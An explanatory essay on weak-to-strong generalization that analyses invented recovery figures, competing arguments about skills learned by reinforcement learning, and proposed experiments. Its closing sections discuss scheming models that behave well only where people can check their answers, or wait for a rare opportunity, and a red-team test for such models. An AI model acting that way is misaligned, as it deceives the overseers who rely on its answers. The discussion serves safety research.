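The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the supervisors score 60% and the ceiling models 80% on both skills. After training on weak labels, the student scores 75% on the pretrained skill and 68% on the RL-built one. The recoveries are:

Pretrained skill: PGR = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 75%

RL-built skill: PGR = (68 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 40%

The difference is 35 percentage points, but each score comes from a limited number of test items. With 1,000 items, a score *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000). That gives about 1.5 points for the supervisor, 1.3 for the ceiling, and 1.4 and 1.5 for the student's two scores. These errors seem small, but the formula for PGR divides them by a gap of only 20 points. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the standard error of the PGR is approximately

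SE(PGR) = √(SE_student² + PGR² × SE_ceiling² + (1 − PGR)² × SE_supervisor²) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The standard error is 8.6 percentage points for the pretrained skill and 9.1 for the RL-built skill. The 95% interval for recovery runs from about 58% to 92% for the pretrained skill and from about 22% to 58% for the RL-built skill. The difference of 35 points has a standard error of 12.5, so its interval runs from about 11 to 59 points. The test would show that recovery differed, but not whether the difference was small or very large.

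The three models for each skill would normally answer the same 1,000 items and get many of the same ones wrong, which usually makes the true uncertainty somewhat smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. The experimenter can account for this by repeatedly drawing 1,000 items at random from the test, with replacement, and recalculating the PGR each time.

Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. If repeating the weak training with a new random seed typically changed the student's score by two points, that alone would add a standard deviation of 10 percentage points to each PGR. With a single run per skill, the interval for the difference would widen to between −2 and 72 points, which includes zero. Adding test items would not reduce the variation between runs, but averaging five runs per skill would narrow the interval to between about 8 and 62 points.

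More runs cannot replace more tasks, because a precise result for one pair of skills could still reflect something peculiar to letter wheels. Hu and colleagues combined results from their 16 benchmarks with a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares two models within each benchmark before pooling the results. The experimenter would likewise calculate the difference in PGR within each matched pair of tasks and then average over the pairs.

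The student's score before weak training can completely change what the result means. The table compares two cases for the RL-built skill in which the scores after weak training are the same.

| | Pretrained skill | RL-built skill, low start | RL-built skill, high start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ceiling | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Student before weak training | 62% | 62% | 78% |
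| Student after weak training | 75% | 68% | 68% |
| Change in points | +13 | +6 | −10 |
| PGR | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of the student's own gain | 72% | 33% | −500% |

If the student started at 62%, the weak labels helped with both skills, but less with the one learned by RL. If it started at 78%, it could already judge letter wheels almost as well as the ceiling model, and training on the weak labels lowered its score by 10 points. Yet the PGR is 40% in both cases.

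The −500% is no more useful as an estimate, because it divides by a two-point gap that 1,000 items can't measure reliably. The loss itself is much clearer, at 10 points with a 95% interval from about 6 to 14. In that case the student didn't need the labels to use its skill, and the experiment measured how many correct judgments it gave up to match a weaker supervisor. To compare this loss across the two skills, the pretrained skill would also have to start near 78%. If it then ended at 75%, the student would have lost 3 points on the pretrained skill and 10 on the one learned by RL.

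## Which results would favor the pessimistic reading?

A recovery of 75% on one skill and 40% on another supports the pessimistic reading only if that reading predicts the difference and the optimistic reading does not. Researchers usually state each view in a sentence or two, which hides the steps they disagree about.

### The two arguments

The pessimistic argument has four premises and a conclusion:

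1. In present experiments, the student's pretraining data show people doing the task or something close to it.
2. Weak labels work in these experiments mainly because they point the student to that human performance.
3. Human text shows no performance beyond the human level, so a model has to learn such skills in another way, for example by reinforcement learning.
4. Weak labels have less to point to when the student learned the skill in another way.
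5. Therefore, recovery will be lower for skills beyond the human level than present results suggest.

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Weak labels work when the student already represents the task well, because they then only have to show which task the supervisor means.
2. Any training that makes a model very good at a task also gives it a representation that weak labels can pick out.
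3. A student with such a representation learns the task from the labels more easily than it learns the supervisor's mistakes.
4. Therefore, recovery will carry over to skills beyond the human level, as long as the student has mastered them.

Both arguments assume that the labels draw out something the student already has, but they differ on whether it has to be a record of human performance.

### Who defends and disputes the premises

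Hardly anyone disputes that the pretraining data for language tasks contain examples of human performance, and Burns and colleagues raised the point about their own experiments. Researchers disagree about whether this is why weak labels work.

The fullest defense of that claim is a 2025 forum post also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*. Its author argues that fine-tuning on weak labels makes the student act like the closest thing in its pretraining data. If so, the student can do only about as well as the best human performance in the data, and can generalize only to the kinds of cases the data cover. The post builds on the explanation by Burns and colleagues but makes a stronger claim, because a model could understand a task without having seen anyone do it. The AlexNet experiment also counts against the post's argument, since the students there had seen no category labels in pretraining.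 Yao and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining, which fits either argument because pretraining on text supplies both human examples and good representations.

Burns and colleagues offered an intuition that skills learned outside pretraining are harder to draw out, but there is little direct evidence for it. The forum post says superhuman results would need a different explanation. It concedes that transformers, the networks behind current language models, may tend to generalize in useful ways that don't come from human data, since ChatGPT can answer questions nobody has asked before. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the success of reinforcement learning with weak rewards is largely decided before it begins. This gives the pessimists some indirect support, but the study did not test skills that reinforcement learning had built. AlphaZero is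 evidence against the pessimistic reading, because it learned without human games and a few labeled positions were still often enough to pick out familiar chess concepts in its network.

Theoretical work by Yao and colleagues and by Awano and Suzuki supports the claim that a good representation is enough. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, a student whose starting direction overlapped the truth by 0.1 never beat its supervisor, while students that started with an overlap of 0.7 or more soon did.

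Burns and colleagues found a related effect in language models. On some of their language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the base model's activations was 72% accurate, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained with correct labels reached 78%. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, closing 60% of the gap.

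The most important open question for the optimistic argument is whether reinforcement learning produces a suitable representation. The mixed results of Chen and colleagues show that learning to solve problems doesn't automatically make a model better at judging solutions.

The optimistic argument also depends on the supervisor's mistakes being hard for the student to learn. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that the student must predict the weak labels imperfectly, because a perfect imitator would do no better than its supervisor. The forum post compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so they learn a mostly corrected version.

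The post also explains how a student can be stronger than its supervisor and still be unable to copy it. Suppose the weak model thinks a coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. If it generates each label separately, the labels look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that can represent both of the weak model's hypotheses, but not a fair coin, can't match these labels. A much stronger student could represent the fair coin too, so the author expects the student to end up imitating the weak model once the gap between them is wide enough. If that is right, good recovery at today's gaps does not guarantee good recovery at larger ones, whether the skill came from reinforcement learning or pretraining.

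### Four possible results

The table covers the proposed comparison, in which a single model has one skill learned in pretraining and another learned by RL. The model learns to judge solutions for each skill from weak labels that are equally good for both.

| Result | Reading that predicts it | Strength of the evidence | Rival explanations to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lower recovery on the RL-built skill | Pessimistic | Strong with the controls in place, weak without them | The RL-built skill is harder to judge, or its supervisor's mistakes are easier to learn |
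| Equal recovery | Optimistic | Moderate | The labels taught both skills from scratch, or the test was too small to detect a gap |
| Higher recovery on the RL-built skill | Neither, though the optimistic reading allows it | Moderate evidence against the pessimistic reading | The student solves each problem itself and ignores the labels |
| Low recovery on both | Neither | Close to none | The supervisors were too poor, or the training method was |

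The pessimistic reading would gain the most support if, with the controls in place, recovery were lower on the skill learned by RL than on the skill learned in pretraining. The main remaining difference between the two skills would then be how the model learned them.

That difference still has two parts, because the model learned one skill from worked examples and the other from rewards, without examples. Low recovery could come from the missing examples, which is the pessimistic reading, or from something about outcome rewards, such as a tendency to tie the skill to long written solutions. Researchers could separate these causes by training a third copy of the model on a few worked examples in the notation before reinforcement learning, but too few for it to pass the test for already having the skill. If the examples raised recovery to the level of the pretrained skill, their absence would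 explain the low recovery. If recovery stayed low, the rewards would be the more likely cause, and developers might be able to fix the problem by changing the reinforcement learning.

Burns and colleagues conjecture that human examples in the pretraining data (pretraining leakage) help prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best on tasks the model expects to see. If the pessimistic reading is right, the shortfall should therefore be larger when the experimenter puts a few weak labels in the prompt than when the model trains on thousands. A difference in how hard the two skills are to judge would not obviously produce this pattern.

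If the student scored low after weak training, a probe trained on correct labels would help explain why. If the probe separated sound solutions from faulty ones much better than the student's verdicts did, the student would represent the truth but give verdicts closer to its supervisor's. Part of the optimistic argument would then hold, and a better training method might recover the rest. A probe that did poorly would suggest that reinforcement learning had not produced a representation suited to judging solutions.

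Equal recovery is harder to establish than a gap. In the invented example with five training runs per skill, the 95% interval for the difference in recovery extended about 27 points either way, so even if the measured difference were zero, there could still be a real shortfall of 25 points. The experimenter would also need the base model's results to show that the labels had not taught the skill.

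Even if an experiment showed precisely that weak supervision works equally well for both kinds of skill, pessimists could still object. Human text covers adding and the alphabet, so a skill with letter wheels learned by reinforcement learning is a new combination of familiar steps. Pessimists could accept that weak labels elicit new combinations but still expect them to fail for a skill whose steps appear in no human text. Because the evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new steps is weak, experiments on language models may not be able to test that version of the argument soon, though experiments on self-taught chess networks would come closer.

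Higher recovery on the RL-built skill than on the pretrained one would contradict the premise that weak labels have less to elicit in RL-built skills. One possible explanation is that the model uses the RL-built skill by default and applies it more reliably. Another is that the model learns mistakes as well as good answers from pretraining data. According to the forum post, imitation becomes easier when those data include text produced by the weak model. The student may have read many typical errors in a familiar skill like arithmetic, and so may recognize its supervisor's errors more easily there than in a notation it has only practiced on its own. The experiment would also need to include problems with many acceptable solutions, to rule out that the student simply solved each problem and compared answers.

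Low recovery on both skills would provide almost no evidence about their origin, because recovery can be low even when relevant human data is plentiful. In reward modeling, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, although there is plenty of human text about what people prefer. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), a co-author of the 2023 paper, described the curves for this task as mostly flat, meaning that larger students gained little over the same supervisor. He took this as some evidence that training on human feedback will not scale to models more capable than people. Low recovery on both skills would strengthen that worry, but a shortage of human data could not explain the result.

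### Why one high number can point two ways

The 94% recovery reported by Yuan and colleagues favors the optimistic reading only if the gain was not already latent in the base model. Repeated sampling of a closely related model suggests that it was. In that case, weak supervision succeeded on a pretrained skill, as both readings predict, and the result is not evidence about skills learned in other ways.

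Another comparison in the same study fits this explanation. When Yuan and colleagues trained the student on LIMO, a collection of high-quality worked solutions, it scored 70.4% on MATH500, compared with 71.2% after imitating all of the small teacher's solutions, right and wrong. If the student had needed to learn the mathematics, the better solutions would probably have helped more. Their quality would matter less if training mainly got the student to write out reasoning it could already do. This is only a hint, because the two sets may have differed in size and style as well as quality.

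*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which tests the W2S-OPD method described earlier, reports a clearer case of a student improving in a way the weak model could hardly have taught it. After training only on mathematics, the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the small expert's 51.8%. Mathematics problems don't teach biology or chemistry, so the student must have already learned much of the science, and the training must have improved either its reasoning or its ability to answer in the expected form. An ordinary version of the method, which trains the student to match the expert directly, reached 54.4%.

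Such methods may also work best when the student already has part of the skill. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Direct-OPD, which rewards the student's own attempts, can fail when the small model's improvement is not meaningful in the situations the student reaches. If the student never attempts the steps of a new skill, there is nothing useful to reward. High recovery figures from these methods therefore probably come from skills the student partly had at the start.

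If a student initially had no sign of the skill under the test described earlier, and then learned it from weak solutions, that would show that a weak teacher can pass on a skill. It would not show whether weak labels can direct a skill that the student had already learned through reinforcement learning.

### How far one result should move an undecided reader

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds that the pessimistic reading is right, after a result, are

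new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the pessimistic reading is right / its probability if the optimistic reading is right)

The probabilities in the following table are invented for illustration. They assume a well-controlled experiment and a reader who starts at 50%.

| Result | Probability if the pessimistic reading is right | Probability if the optimistic reading is right | New probability of the pessimistic reading |
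|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lower on the RL-built skill | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Equal | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| Higher on the RL-built skill | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Low on both | 20% | 20% | 50% |

If the optimistic reading is correct, the first result still has a 20% chance of occurring, because the controls could miss something or the invented notation could be peculiar in some way. The result is three times as likely if the pessimistic reading is correct, so seeing it moves the odds for that reading from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. A reader who started with a 20% probability for the pessimistic reading would end at 43%.

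Without the controls, a shortfall would be more likely under either reading, because a poorer supervisor or a harder task could cause it. If a shortfall had a 65% chance under the pessimistic reading and a 45% chance under the optimistic one, a reader who gave the pessimistic reading a 50% probability would raise it only to 59%. A single high recovery figure on a skill that may have been latent is even weaker evidence. If that result had an 80% chance under the pessimistic reading and an 85% chance under the optimistic one, the same reader would lower the 50% only to 48%.

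A second experiment with the same result would raise the probability from 75% to 90%, but only if its possible flaws were unrelated to those of the first. A chess experiment would therefore add more than repeating the test with the same notations and model family. If the second experiment found equal recovery, the probability would return to 50%. The calculation also treats the two readings as the only possibilities, although human data could account for part of the recovery and a good representation for the rest. In that case, the size of the shortfall would matter more than which reading is closer to the truth.

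### What no result would settle

In all these experiments, a small model takes the place of a human supervisor. Leike called the inference from small models to humans "more of a reasoning by analogy than actually a proof", because people differ from small models. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this inference by having third-graders label data for a strong model. This would include real human errors, but a child's mistakes about school subjects may not resemble an expert's mistakes about work that no person understands.

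Reinforcement learning can also make human supervisors less accurate. Leike described an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. As the team trained the model with rewards only for correct answers, the judges became less accurate. In another version, the team also trained the model to convince a small checking model, which had to tell the first model's honest solutions from another model's deliberately wrong ones. The judges then became faster and more accurate, but the model ended up much less capable than it did when trained for correctness alone. The proposed comparison would miss this effect because it holds the supervisors' accuracy equal. People might do worse at supervising a skill learned by RL even if weak labels of a fixed quality worked as well for it as for a pretrained skill.

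Weak human labels may be avoidable for some purposes. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh proposes training models on difficult subjects where people can give good labels, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols, and relying on them to generalize to equally difficult subjects where people can't. This depends on generalization between subjects, and comparing two skills using weak labels for each doesn't measure that.

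The experiments also can't show whether a student would imitate its supervisor's beliefs. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. A model trained on human text has had extensive practice predicting what people think, including their mistakes. The students had no comparable practice predicting small models, and the larger students seemed to be worse at it. Recovery may therefore look better with model supervisors than it would with human ones. An experimenter could add the weak supervisor's writing to the student's pretraining data and see whether recovery falls, but the student would still have had far less practice predicting that supervisor than predicting people.

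The forum post suggests limiting the total influence of the weak labels, so that each further label counts for less and the labels together are never enough to make the student a perfect imitator. Its author doesn't expect this to make superhuman performance any more likely.

Finally, recovery measures accuracy on questions whose answers the experimenters know, while Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model's reporting what it believes. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on the 2023 work, describes the hope that a model could learn the concept of truth from questions people can answer and apply it to questions they can't. But a student could score perfectly on the questions people can answer and still answer the others falsely.

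Leike argues that solving elicitation would go a long way toward solving deception, because models that apply their full ability could serve as monitors, and a model that puts all its ability into a task has none left for plotting. He concedes that a deceptive model could behave well on most tasks and wait for a rare opportunity. According to Ansh, tests with held-back answers are enough to compare methods if models are not scheming against their developers. If they are, a model might recognize the subjects in which people can check its answers and behave well only there, and researchers can measure recovery in those same subjects.

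In Ansh's suggested test for that case, one team alters a model so that it tries to defeat a training method, and another team has to show that the method still works. The test may be too strict for methods that rely on a model's internal activations, because the first team could change those activations in ways that a scheming model probably could not. Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, but does not think this rules out the approach.
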